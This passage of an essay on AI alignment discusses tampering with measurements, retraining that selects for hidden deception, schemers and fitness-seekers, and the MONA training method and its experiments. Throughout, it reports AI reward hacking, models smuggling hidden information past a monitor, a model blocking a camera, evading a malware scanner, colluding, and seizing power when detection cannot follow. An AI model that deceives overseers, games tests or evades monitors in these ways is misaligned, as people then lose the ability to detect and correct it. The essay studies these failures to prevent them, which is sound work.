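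Christiano expects that law enforcement would eventually hide its failures and suppress complaints, so that fewer complaints were recorded and people felt safer. He thinks people would cope for a while by noticing such problems, choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. But he expects these fixes to become too complicated for people to work out by reasoning alone. People would then use trial and error to find the fixes too, and judge them by some other easily measured goal, perhaps over a longer period.

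### Do organisations that chase short-term measures fail?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that easily measured goals would win out. He argued that pursuing them helps an organisation only if its success depends on people who watch the measures, and otherwise tends to backfire. A company that pushes for fast revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth, and a company that does everything to keep its customers this month may lose them over several years. He was more worried about organisations that depend on politicians who look only at simple measures. But he thought the pressure on politicians themselves was fairly weak, since they ignore most of what economists tell them about raising national income.

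Christiano replied that making money, gaining users and surviving for a long time are also easy to measure. Firms can pursue them because each long-term measure connects to a series of shorter-term ones, such as this quarter's sales.

Ngo also asked how an AI-run police force would stop outside surveys from exposing its failures. It would need a broad understanding of the world, he argued, and people could more easily teach vague, worthwhile goals to an AI with that much understanding. Christiano answered that he had meant such capable systems all along. The AI may understand perfectly well what it is doing, but the people choosing between AI systems don't, so they choose by trial and error, which works only for results they can measure. Ngo later said that he no longer fully endorsed his criticism, because he had read the essay as being about narrower tools. (They also disagreed about whether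 training on short tasks would produce good behaviour on long ones.)

Ngo's examples show that bankruptcy and lost customers can correct a firm that is merely impatient, but Christiano's reply shows that this correction has limits. If a firm manipulates its customers for ten years and stays profitable, its profits over that period don't show whether its customers were better off.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a real product, a mental health chatbot called Ash. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They trained a model to predict 39 aspects of users' behaviour, some over the next few messages and others over several days, including whether the user would come back. The chatbot then drafted several replies and chose the one with the best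 predictions. The researchers compared different ways of weighting the predictions by continuing 1,500 conversations with a simulated user.

Choosing replies only by whether the user was likely to return raised predicted returns by less than half as much as choosing them by a mixture of 26 signals, because a single reply makes very little difference to whether somebody comes back days later. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer quick signals even when the result they want comes much later.

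Flattery worked much better. Rewarding only signs that the user agreed with the chatbot achieved 95% of the mixture's gain in predicted returns. Users also wrote shorter messages and showed less distress with versions that aimed at agreement, appreciation and similar signals. Zhu and colleagues think this happened because users revealed less about themselves, not because they felt better. To someone who looked only at return visits and signs of distress, both would have appeared to improve.

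These comparisons come from simulated users and from a company assessing its own product. Slingshot reports that a version it released also brought more real users back. It measured return visits rather than scores on a standard depression questionnaire because it is hard to get enough users to fill one in. It argues that people can't benefit from a chatbot they have abandoned, and that heavier use of Ash goes along with greater improvement in symptoms. These are reasonable grounds for counting return visits, but they don't show that every way of increasing them helps people.

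In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected more broadly to Christiano's essay. Economists have written a lot about people who hire agents they can't fully observe. The agents usually gain something at their employers' expense, but Hanson knows of no finding that smarter agents make this worse. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch hiring advisers, and doubts that more capable candidates would leave the child worse off. As AI systems improve, he expects the losses to grow roughly in proportion to the benefits.

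Hanson's argument is a good reason not to assume that every gain in ability makes the problem worse. But he also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy information about results and impatient employers. A longer evaluation period addresses the impatience but not the hidden actions, and it may make information about results noisier, because more outside causes affect the results over time.

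### When waiting helps

Four things that the coding AI might do for a good first-hour score show how much depends on the kind of failure.

| What the AI did | After an hour | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote code that slowly fills up the disk | Nothing looks wrong | The servers have crashed and engineers have found the cause | Engineers fixed it long ago |
| Switched off the backups | Nothing looks wrong | Nothing looks wrong unless a disk has failed | A disk has probably failed and taken data with it |
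| Deleted complaints | Few complaints on record | Few complaints on record, though customers would say otherwise if asked | Few complaints on record, and many customers have left for reasons nobody can trace |
| Made the shop hard to stop using | Visits are up | Visits and revenue are up | Visits and revenue are still up |

Waiting works well for the full disk, because the AI can't prevent the crash, everyone notices it, and the damage is small. Waiting also reveals the faulty backups eventually, but only after the business has lost data. It would do better to spend an afternoon trying to restore a backup, which reveals the same fault without the loss.

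In the case of the deleted complaints, a second source of information helps more than a longer wait. Calling fifty customers after a week would probably reveal more than reading the official record after a decade. The calls help only if the AI can't influence them, so the business shouldn't let the AI choose which customers to call.

Waiting also delays correction. A business that scores code after a year is judging an AI it may already have replaced, and every decision made in the meantime adds to the latency in Christiano's account of low stakes. The delay is worthwhile if the later evidence is better. In the last row of the table, the later evidence is no better, because the business is counting visits and revenue when it should be asking whether customers are glad they spent so much time in the shop. Ten years of good figures would only make the business more confident in the AI.

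## What happens when failures found late are trained away

Suppose the business does call fifty customers, and several describe complaints missing from the official record. Its engineers trace the gap to code the AI wrote. They now have real examples of tampering, and the easiest response is to label them as bad, add them to the training data and retrain the AI. Christiano thinks this would be a very bad way to fix the problem.

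The tampering itself worries him less. He expects small cases and doesn't think they matter much. He made what he called a wild guess of 40% that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods. Even that outcome would have an upside, because it would give alignment researchers a concrete fault to work on. The danger he describes comes from the repair, which goes like this:

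1. The AI writes code that hides a fault, and the first-hour results look good.
2. Months later, people find out. They may have talked to users directly, noticed that customers weren't coming back, or seen that the resource figures were obviously fake.
3. They label the incidents as examples of what not to do and train the AI on them.
4. The AI stops tampering in those ways.

The AI may now have learned not to tamper with people's measurements, or only not to tamper in ways that people will catch later. The new training data can't distinguish these lessons, because it contains only tampering that people caught. An AI that went on deleting complaints from customers whom nobody would ever call would look the same as one that had stopped.

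If the AI learns only to avoid getting caught, its goal also comes to cover a longer period. Before the retraining, nothing after the first hour affected its score. Now a discovery in the sixth month lowers the score, so by Carlsmith's definition the episode has become at least six months long. An AI that wants a high score on the episode has to consider, while it writes the code, what people might find out over the next six months. Even if it plans over long periods only about as well as a person, as Christiano supposes, it can use its much greater short-term skills to stop people from noticing its mistakes.

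People may then discover subtler tampering after three years and train that away too. Each round removes failures that people could still correct. Christiano fears that after enough rounds, only failures that people can't correct will remain, for instance because AI systems have permanently taken power away from them.

A model could also learn something much narrower. After two hundred examples of deleted complaints, it might stop deleting complaints but go on faking the resource figures. The training would have fixed little, but the AI's goal would be as short-term as before and its next failure just as easy to find. Christiano's argument applies to models capable enough to work out what the penalised examples have in common.

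### A kind of overfitting

Christiano compares this to overfitting, where a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples so closely that it does badly on anything else. People want an AI that does nothing bad, but they train it on whether they eventually noticed something bad. The AI can do very well by that standard and still do bad things that nobody notices.

Barak described a smaller version of the problem. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a second model, which predicts how people would rate each answer. At first, people's real ratings rise along with the predicted ones. If training goes on too long, the language model learns to give answers that the second model overrates, and the real ratings fall while the predicted ones keep rising.

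The usual way to detect overfitting is to set some examples aside and test the model on them after training. But if the business sets aside a fifth of the tampering incidents it has found, somebody noticed those too, so a good result on them doesn't show whether the model still tampers in ways that nobody notices. A thorough audit whose results are kept out of training would be a better test. Christiano thinks well-organised people could most likely find out by experiment whether their models had really stopped tampering.

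Barak also questioned whether the business needs to keep training the AI after release. He compared the AI to a consultant with thousands of years of experience who arrives to do one project. Christiano replied that if the consultant starts manipulating the measurements, the business will have to respond and will be tempted to penalise the behaviour. Redwood Research thinks companies are reasonably likely to train their AIs on real use, because they will notice sloppy or deceptive work and want to get rid of it.

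Barak also hoped that people would divide the work between AIs with opposing aims, with one writing code and another scored on finding bugs. Christiano agrees that this will probably happen and is fairly optimistic about it. But a tester that gets credit for serious bugs has a reason to exaggerate them, and if people discover the exaggerations later and train them away, the tester gets a longer-term goal too.

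### More patience without a new goal

Retraining might make an AI more patient without changing what it wants. Ajeya Cotra imagines such a case in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes. A company called Magma has trained an AI called Alex, which tries to get as much reward as it can. Researchers catch Alex doing something outrageous, such as bypassing the company's security. They give that action a large negative reward, search Alex's history for similar actions, and create situations in which it might misbehave again so that they can train against those too.

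Cotra expects these measures to reduce detectable misconduct dramatically. With them in place, Alex earns the most reward by avoiding anything that people could plausibly punish later. A swift and successful seizure of power remains attractive, because nobody could lower Alex's score afterwards. Cotra assumes that Magma responds in the most obvious way and keeps racing ahead. A more cautious company might stop at the first warning.

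*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* calls this process a ratchet, because each time developers catch and punish a strategy, a more patient or harder-to-detect version of it remains. It continues because the developers still want useful work from Alex, so they train against what they found instead of pausing.

### A population of AI systems

Christiano points out that people could get the same result without training on the incidents. Suppose 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. The short-term systems take every opportunity to tamper, people eventually notice, and businesses stop using them. The systems with long-term goals behave well for the time being, so businesses keep them.

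Suppose, for illustration, that each round of discoveries removes half of the remaining systems with short-term goals and none of those with long-term goals. If 5 out of 100 systems start with long-term goals, all 5 remain after five rounds, along with about 3 of the 95 short-term systems. The long-term share has then risen from 5% to 63%, and after ten rounds it is 98%.

It matters a great deal whether systems with long-term goals really do escape notice. If a fraction *l* of them survives each round, and a fraction *s* of the short-term systems does, then the ratio of long-term to short-term systems after *n* rounds is

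(5/95) × (l/s)ⁿ.

Keeping *s* at one half gives these results:

| Long-term systems caught in each round | Long-term share after five rounds | Long-term share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 98% |
| 10% | 50% | 95% |
| 25% | 29% | 75% |
| 40% | 12% | 25% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 2% | 1% |

Occasional mistakes by the long-term systems slow the growth of their share without preventing it. But their share never grows if people catch them as often as the short-term systems, and it shrinks if people catch them more often. They could well make many mistakes at first. A system might wrongly conclude that training is over and reveal its aims, or lose points by avoiding a risky trick that would have raised its first-hour score.

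The example also leaves out honest systems, which do the job properly. Suppose there are five of those, five with long-term goals and ninety with short-term ones. After ten rounds, the honest and long-term systems would each make up almost exactly half of those left. Removing systems whose failures are found late doesn't favour long-term systems over honest ones, since neither gets caught. But selecting on the first-hour score might favour the long-term systems. If businesses also dropped a tenth of the honest systems in every round because their early scores looked less impressive, long-term systems would make up 73% of those left and honest ones 26%.

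Slow discovery also makes each round take longer. People can get through ten rounds in ten weeks if they usually discover a failure within a week, but ten rounds take twenty years if discovery takes two, and most businesses will have replaced their AI several times by then. This selection therefore removes the quickly discovered failures first and works more and more slowly on those that remain.

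### Carrying a goal from short tasks to long ones

An AI might also acquire longer-term goals without being trained against failures found late. Suppose its training tasks last at most a month, and a business then gives it a two-year project. After the first month, its behaviour will depend on whatever the short tasks happened to teach it. Christiano and Ngo disagreed about what that would be.

Ngo doubted that a narrow goal would carry over from short timescales to long ones. Reducing reported crime over the next ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over a year, so training an AI on the first doesn't define what the goal means for the second. He thought a general habit of following instructions was much more likely to carry over, because developers can train it on a huge variety of tasks. An AI with that habit would have no particular preference for results that are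 easy to measure.

Christiano replied that "do what the person giving the instructions would rate highly" is just as natural a habit, and that extending either habit to a two-year project is an equally big step. When the two habits lead to different actions in training, aiming for high ratings scores better, because fooling the rater raises the score. Ngo answered that an AI isn't very good at fooling people for most of its training. It sees the instructions but not necessarily the score, so it may settle on doing as people ask before deception would earn it higher scores.

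They also disagreed about the evidence people would have. Ngo distinguished measurements cheap enough to train on from more expensive ones that people use to decide whether to keep an AI in service. One participant in their discussion guessed that an expensive measurement might cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, because people need to make it only once. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines to spend years studying what the most powerful AI systems do. An AI that had never trained on those studies would have had no practice at fooling them, so doing well on them would be good evidence that it had learned what people wanted.

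Christiano expected the gap to be smaller. He thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of year-long plans to train on. If training can already cover time spans from one second to one month, a range of more than a million to one, then extending it from a month to two years is only another factor of 24. People would also look for training methods that did well on the hard-to-collect measurements, so those measurements would gradually stop being an independent check.

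Ngo replied that trial and error over years is a weak force because it is so slow. People get most of their results by designing things and testing them over days or weeks. This is also a fair objection to the population example, where each later round might take years.

Christiano's central concern was that a good long-term record might not identify a good AI. The AI might go on seeking high ratings over longer periods, or it might have some unrelated goal and earn high ratings to gain influence. Either would look good over long horizons, so developers could not discover which training methods produce a helpful AI by comparing the results. He imagined a simplified case in which developers train AI systems on people's judgements after a week and choose among them by judgements after a year, but really care about judgements after a century. He thought there was a significant chance of getting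 systems that did well for the year but not indefinitely.

He wasn't predicting failure, though. He usually argues to pessimists that people who really try have at least a 25% or 50% chance of getting the behaviour they want, and to optimists that the chance is at most 50% or 75%. Neither he nor Ngo had measured how goals carry over from short tasks to long ones, and Ngo thought the idea of a "natural" generalisation needed much more study.

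### Models that want whatever gets them selected

The two 2026 essays by Redwood Research describe more possibilities than short-term and long-term goals. They call a model a fitness-seeker if it wants to do well in whatever process decides which AI behaviour survives. One such model might want a high score, and another might want to be released. These types are simplified, and a real model would probably have a mixture of motives.

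A return-on-the-action seeker has even narrower goals than a reward-on-the-episode seeker. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens an individual action according to its return, which adds up the rewards that follow it. If *rₜ* is the reward at step *t*, and γ again makes later rewards count for less, the return is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Developers often give a language model a single reward at the end of a task. Every action is then rewarded for the same final result, so a model that cares only about the return on its current action behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. The model that cares only about its current action might still be less dangerous, because seizing control in a single action would be nearly impossible. Redwood Research doesn't put much trust in this, since the model might still cooperate with itself across actions. If it eventually gained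 control of the rewards, it could reward the other actions that helped while giving up almost nothing.

A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the AI that does the work after release. It will give up reward if a high score would make developers suspicious, so it would not reveal itself in an honest test.

| Type of model | What it wants | Would developers notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Return-on-the-action seeker | The best return on its current action | Probably, from much the same signs as a reward seeker |
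| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | A high score on the current episode | Probably, at some point before it becomes dangerous |
| Deployment influence-seeker | To keep shaping what the AI does after release | Much less likely, because detection could cost it its place |
| Schemer | Long-term power | Much less likely, for the same reason |

An influence-seeker usually cares about a shorter period than a schemer. It may consider only the current choice between models, or the time it expects to be in use, whereas a schemer may plan for decades. But once an influence-seeker is safely in use and has most of the influence it can get for now, any small concern it has for the distant future may start to guide its decisions.

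Suppose an honest test shows that the coding AI will rewrite its own score, and its developers train it until it leaves the score alone. The trained AI may want to do the job properly, but it may equally be a reward seeker that no longer believes the test, an influence-seeker, or a schemer. The test result is the same in each case, so the developers have lost their warning sign.

Keeping the test out of the training data doesn't completely solve this. Developers who train a model twenty different ways and release the version with the cleanest test results have still selected for clean results. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to work out why a change in training made a model look more aligned before they trust the improvement. It thinks a company with no competitors would not find it especially hard to avoid overfitting. But a company that avoids overfitting may keep discovering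 that its models are misaligned. It must then release a model it knows to be misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind.

Training may also work against schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning, that it should seek a high score only because this will help it later. If that reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it doesn't improve the score and may fade away. The model would then seek fitness for its own sake. It could be an ordinary reward seeker, but it could also be an influence-seeker, which is still hard to detect.

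### Reward beyond the episode

A model that wants reward might care about its scores in other episodes as well as the current one, perhaps including the scores of every copy that shares its weights. Anders Woodruff considers such a model, called a beyond-episode reward seeker, essentially a schemer. It has a reason to cooperate with other copies, stay in use, and protect its goals from further training.

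Training might give a model this wider goal at first. The texts that language models first learn from usually describe an AI as a single thing with a single name, and developers often try to give a model one consistent character. The model may therefore treat all its copies as itself. Changing its goal from reward for all its copies to reward for the current episode might then be a small step, because both goals concern reward.

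Some kinds of training would encourage that adjustment. Suppose developers score a model on a task, then separately on whether it honestly reports any cheating. A model that cares only about the current episode has every reason to confess, since confessing raises its second score. A model that cares about later episodes might keep quiet to stop developers from closing the loophole, and it would lose points for doing so. Repeated training could therefore make its goals shorter-term, the opposite of what Christiano fears. But the model might instead learn to protect its longer-term goal by confessing when it has to. Developers who inspect models and reject the ones that misbehave would tend to favour a model that does this.

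If a near-future model is a reward seeker, Woodruff tentatively gives a 55% chance that it is on-episode, a 25% chance that it is beyond-episode and protects its goals, and a 20% chance that it is beyond-episode and doesn't protect them. He thinks the on-episode kind is most likely partly because he doubts that near-future models will be very good at protecting their goals.

### What retraining has done so far

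Later feedback can correct a model without making it more deceptive. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, hindsight training led a chatbot to give better advice, but the chatbot had no control over what customers learned after buying. The experiment did not test what happens after several rounds, or when the AI can also influence the later evidence.

The released version of OpenAI's o3 cheated less in tests than the late training version, but this drop is harder to interpret because it may be partly due to o3 getting better at recognising traps. The test results don't show how much of the drop would carry over to work o3 believed nobody was checking.

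In another experiment, researchers produced a model that hacked its rewards, using some environments from real training. They then asked it to write instructions for a tool to detect reward hacking. The model reasoned about how to make the tool less effective, although nobody was going to use the tool on its current episode. This is weak evidence that a model trained to cheat on individual tasks can start to protect cheating more generally. Since the researchers set out to create a reward hacker, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one. It also doesn't show that punishment caused the behaviour.

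Developers also can't settle the matter by asking the model. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* reports an informal trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 was offered payments to find out what it wanted. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more if it completed the task. In the other, it refused to choose. A summary of its reasoning included the words "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". That may be true, but a model whose training had penalised any sign of reward-seeking might well give the same answer.

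Redwood Research notes that developers can still see plenty of misconduct in today's models, so training has evidently not yet removed all the visible failures and left only hidden ones. This is somewhat reassuring about current models, but it doesn't show how many failures have already become harder to see.

### Ways to correct a model without teaching it to hide

Developers can try to prevent a bad lesson through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may cheat to get a high score. Cheating then counts as following instructions, so the model can score well without learning to disobey. After training, the developers withdraw the permission. Redwood Research considers the technique promising, but warns that it could draw the model's attention to protecting its goals from training, which is part of what makes a schemer dangerous. It suggests adding a smaller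 amount of training without the permission, on tasks where developers are confident they can judge the work accurately.

Developers could also give the AI the reward it seeks. Many reward seekers would take few resources to satisfy, and *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes guaranteeing such a model nearly full reward as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers, plus a small bonus for good work. Suppose that ordinary work earns an AI an average reward of 0.6, a successful seizure of power earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. An AI that maximises its average reward would try to seize power once it thought its chance of success was above 60%. If the developers promised it a reward of 1 for cooperating, and it was 95% sure they would keep their word, it would wait until it thought its chance was above 95%.

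The guarantee might make the AI lazier, and it doesn't address goals that take a lot of resources to satisfy. If an AI cares mostly about reward but a little about long-term power, satisfying its wish for reward could leave it free to concentrate on power. It would still have a strong reason not to get caught, because it would then lose the reward. A sufficiently powerful AI might also stop relying on its developers' promises and take what it wants.

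The business could instead stop using the AI and investigate the missing complaints. Redwood Research thinks clear evidence of misconduct might persuade developers to slow down and pay for more careful training and better supervision, which could plausibly break the ratchet. But Redwood knows of no great method for correcting a misaligned model apart from training against the misconduct, which might not work. The business could also scrap the AI and build another. If it scraps three and keeps the fourth, it still won't know whether the fourth is honest or has only avoided the checks that exposed the others.

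## Whether judging each step in advance avoids the problem

Retraining an AI on failures that people find late gives it a reason to consider what they might find later. Developers could instead stop later results from affecting the score of any earlier action. If next month's complaint figures can't raise the score for today's code, training won't reward the coding AI for arranging today to falsify them. The business still wants code that works next month, so its reviewers have to judge each action in advance by how useful they expect it to be.

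In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, the research organisation Ought also gives a reason unrelated to deception for judging how an AI reasons. Long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research rarely produce results to train on, so developers who want AI to help with them have to judge its reasoning. Ought expects that, in the long term, this training will help avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game measures of results.

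### How MONA works

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) turns the idea into a training rule. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, π, which selects an action *a* in each situation *s*. If *r* is the reward for an action, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that satisfies

π(sᵢ) = argmax over a of [ r(sᵢ, a) + expected value of (γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …) ].

"Argmax over a" means the action that makes the expression after it as large as possible, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing now can still be the best choice if it leads to high rewards later. MONA drops all the later rewards:

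π(s) = argmax over a of r(s, a), where r(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, which is often zero until the task is finished. The other part, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This forecast lets a system trained one step at a time learn actions whose benefits come much later.

Suppose the coding AI first decides how the shop will record errors and then writes the shop's code. A complete log records every error, while a filtered log drops most of them for a reason that sounds technical. The reviewers don't realise that the filter will hide faults, but they find it a little odd. The scores below are invented and assume γ = 1.

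| | Complete log | Filtered log |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' score for the log | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| First-hour score for the code | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, so it teaches the AI to filter the log. When MONA trains the choice of log, it compares only the reviewers' scores, so it teaches the AI to keep the complete log. It then teaches the AI to write the best code it can with that log in place. Ordinary training would have favoured the complete log only if the reviewers had preferred it by more than 0.4, whereas with MONA any preference is enough, even if they never work out what the filter was for. But if they had thought the filter looked tidy and given it 0.61, MONA would have taught the AI to install it.

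The reviewers scored the log under both rules, so judging individual steps is not enough. David Lindner, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped develop MONA, told Filan in 2025 that people now often use "process supervision" to mean scoring each step and then training on the sum. Adding the scores brings back the reward for filtering the log.

*MONA* makes the claim more precise with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An AI has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these paths run through every later situation and reward, but with MONA they stop at the current step. One of the remaining paths runs through the approval, so the AI still has an incentive to make its proposals look good.

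MONA therefore aims to prevent some failures that people can't detect, rather than to help people detect them. A business that used it would be no better at noticing a deleted complaint. The business could still call fifty customers to check, as long as it didn't use their answers to rescore the AI's earlier actions.

This also distinguishes MONA from punishing whatever a monitor catches. *MONA* describes a hypothetical AI that learns to make money by emailing ransomware. A scanner then detects the malicious code. If developers train the AI against the scanner, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't reward the compression, because compressed code doesn't look any more useful to the overseer, even if the overseer never thought about compression.

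### Three experiments

*MONA* compares the two rules in three artificial tasks. Both rules use the same rewards and differ only in whether later rewards count towards earlier actions.

In the programming task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness, and the program scored well if it passed the tests. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and evaluated it on 500 others, using separate, reliable tests to check whether its programs worked. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. For example, it might check only that an empty list gives zero and then write a program that always returns zero. The MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the reliable ones.

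Filan asked why the MONA-trained model didn't write trivial tests too, since they were correct. Lindner thought it was mainly because the Gemini copy doing the scoring rated thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He considers this preference realistic, because a human reviewer would also find ten near-identical tests strange. But the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, and MONA's success here probably depended on the scorer's slight preference, which happened to favor better tests.

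The researchers also had to tell Gemini that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have taught it little. They suspect the instruction subtly affected what it learned.

In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. The researchers set up the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Judging applicants by whether their income exceeded their expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. A monitor deducted points for any hint of nationality.

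After ordinary training, the model made better decisions than it could have made without knowing applicants' nationality, yet the monitor almost never penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model did much worse, so it must have been passing the information along. It seems to have done this through tone. One summary praised a Welsh woman's "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary for an otherwise identical English woman warned that she had very little money left over. The MONA-trained model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its results.

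In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid it. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. So the experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to pass hidden information from one step to the next, but weak evidence that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding.

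The third task took place in a simple grid simulation, where an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned a point for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 points for each step it took. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The researchers based approval on how many points a well-behaved agent would go on to earn from each position. Such an agent would push in only one box even if the camera were blocked, so blocking it earned no extra approval.

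With MONA, the agent left the camera alone. It began to block the camera as the researchers counted rewards from more steps ahead, up to 50. They then added random errors to the approval. When these were large, an agent trained one step at a time often failed at the task, but Lindner told Filan that counting roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced good behaviour. Lengthening the period further made the agent cheat. Lindner also called random errors a fairly mild test, since an overseer with a consistent bias might keep approving the steps that set up a trick.

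Ordinary training doesn't always find such tricks. The researchers also built an auction game in which two bidders could profit by taking turns to win at tiny prices. The bidders tried to collude, even using the size of their opening bids as a secret signal, but their collusion never became stable, and they ended up behaving as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect that problems with their complicated training set-up were the cause.

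Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to test MONA in realistic settings but hadn't managed to, and that nobody would really build a coding agent the way they did. The experiments show that MONA can remove an incentive that researchers added on purpose, but not how much it would help, or how much it would reduce performance, on work that people want done.

### When overseers approve of the wrong thing

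MONA's protection depends on approving each step without measuring what happened afterwards. The researchers tested this in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, then approving the summary if the decision was right. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy responded to it. Training one step at a time no longer helped, because the approval now depended on the later result.

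*MONA* ranks six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer produces the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predict how well they could finish the task themselves after this step | They reject good steps that they couldn't follow up |
| Predict how useful the step will be if the AI carries on | They may overrate a step that merely looks good |
| Ask a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may count success that comes from cheating |
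| Finish the task themselves, in a simulation or for real, and score the result | The AI may steer them into completing the trick |
| Let the AI finish the task in a simulation and score the result | It can still learn any trick that works in the simulation |
| Let the AI finish the task for real and score the result | This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

According to Filan, a forecast becomes dangerous when overseers foresee that a step will lead to a high score but don't foresee the trick behind it. They have no special reason to approve the step if they don't foresee the high score, and they will refuse if they foresee both the score and the trick. For instance, an AI might propose to set up a company and give it a profit target. The overseers can tell that the company will probably reach the target, but not that it will do so by breaking the law.

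Lindner thought overseers would rarely know so much about the result while knowing so little about how the AI would achieve it, though he agreed that this could happen with a prediction market. He had no general method for avoiding the problem.

Overseers could also unintentionally let results influence their judgments. If they repeatedly see that shops with filtered logs report excellent first hours, they may start to approve of filtered logs. The falsified results would then still influence training, only more slowly.

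### Bad actions that fit into one step

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking that needs only one step. Lindner told Filan that in the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test, and that the team discouraged this by penalising long programs. A chatbot can also get immediate approval by flattering a user in a single reply.

Hindsight feedback, which improved the advice in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, can reduce flattery. But *MONA* warns that judging actions by their outcomes can bring back multi-step tricks. It recommends combining the MONA method with better ways to judge single steps, such as giving reviewers AI assistance.

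Much therefore depends on the size of each step. A reviewer will probably object if the coding AI proposes a single command that deletes complaints, but could much more easily miss that command in a 3,000-line script. *MONA* advises developers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well below the size an AI would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. Lindner gave Filan the example of an AI that works on a research task for an hour before someone judges its approach, instead of working for a day and being judged on the final result. Nobody knows how short the steps would need to be for a strongly superhuman AI, but they might need to be very short.

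Developers can also compromise by counting rewards from the next few steps. This usually makes a system more capable and gives it more room to cheat, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An AI that considers one step takes the first path, for a total of 91. An AI that considers two steps compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, for a total of −91. An AI that considers all three steps takes the first path again. An AI that considers only one step can also stumble into a long trick if the set-up happens to be rewarded immediately. *MONA* therefore does not prove that short-sighted training rules out long tricks, but it argues that an AI is much less likely to find one by accident than by searching for it.

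### What it costs in capability

With ordinary training, people only have to recognise a good result, and training finds the actions that lead to it. A manager who can't tell whether a business plan will succeed can still see after a year whether it made money. MONA makes the overseer predict whether a plan will succeed, so an AI can't learn from an excellent plan whose merits nobody foresees.

Defenders of judging each step in advance can reply that somebody has to make long-range predictions, since developers can't wait decades to score each action. If the AI makes those predictions while pursuing an imperfect score, it may find ways to raise the score that people would hate. This is a good reason to have people predict the effects of a climate policy, but a weaker reason to ignore results that arrive tomorrow and that the AI can't tamper with.

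Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks the loss of performance could be much more than modest. His *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* examines a similar proposal that Holden Karnofsky had explained to him, and he later noted that people now also call it MONA. Once AI is capable enough for alignment to matter most, he expects the loss to be very large and "potentially infinite", meaning that an AI supervised this way might be unable to do anything significant. His view assumes that future AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does during a lifetime, and he says it might not apply to systems like language models.

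*MONA* includes a theorem that answers the strongest version of this objection. Let V_π(s) be the total reward that an expert with policy π can expect from situation *s* onwards. Suppose the approval for each action is exactly the reward the expert could expect to collect after that action. A perfectly trained MONA system then satisfies

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s)

in every situation, because at each step it can choose the expert's action or a better one. So MONA can surpass the expert whose judgement it learns from. The theorem doesn't say by how much, and it assumes that the expert's forecasts are exact. If the approval came from a perfect policy, MONA would find a perfect policy too, but an overseer who could supply such approval would already know the value of every possible action.

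Lindner is optimistic because he thinks judging an idea is easier than having it. He told Filan that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he would never have thought of it. An AI trained on such judgements might therefore become much better at research than he is. He hopes MONA could take AI far enough beyond human ability to automate alignment research, though he doesn't claim it could match everything ordinary training might achieve.

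Filan and Lindner also discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Many experts at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. *MONA* says that its method would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it got beyond that level. Lindner liked the idea, and the experiment would begin to settle a disagreement that so far depends mostly on intuition.

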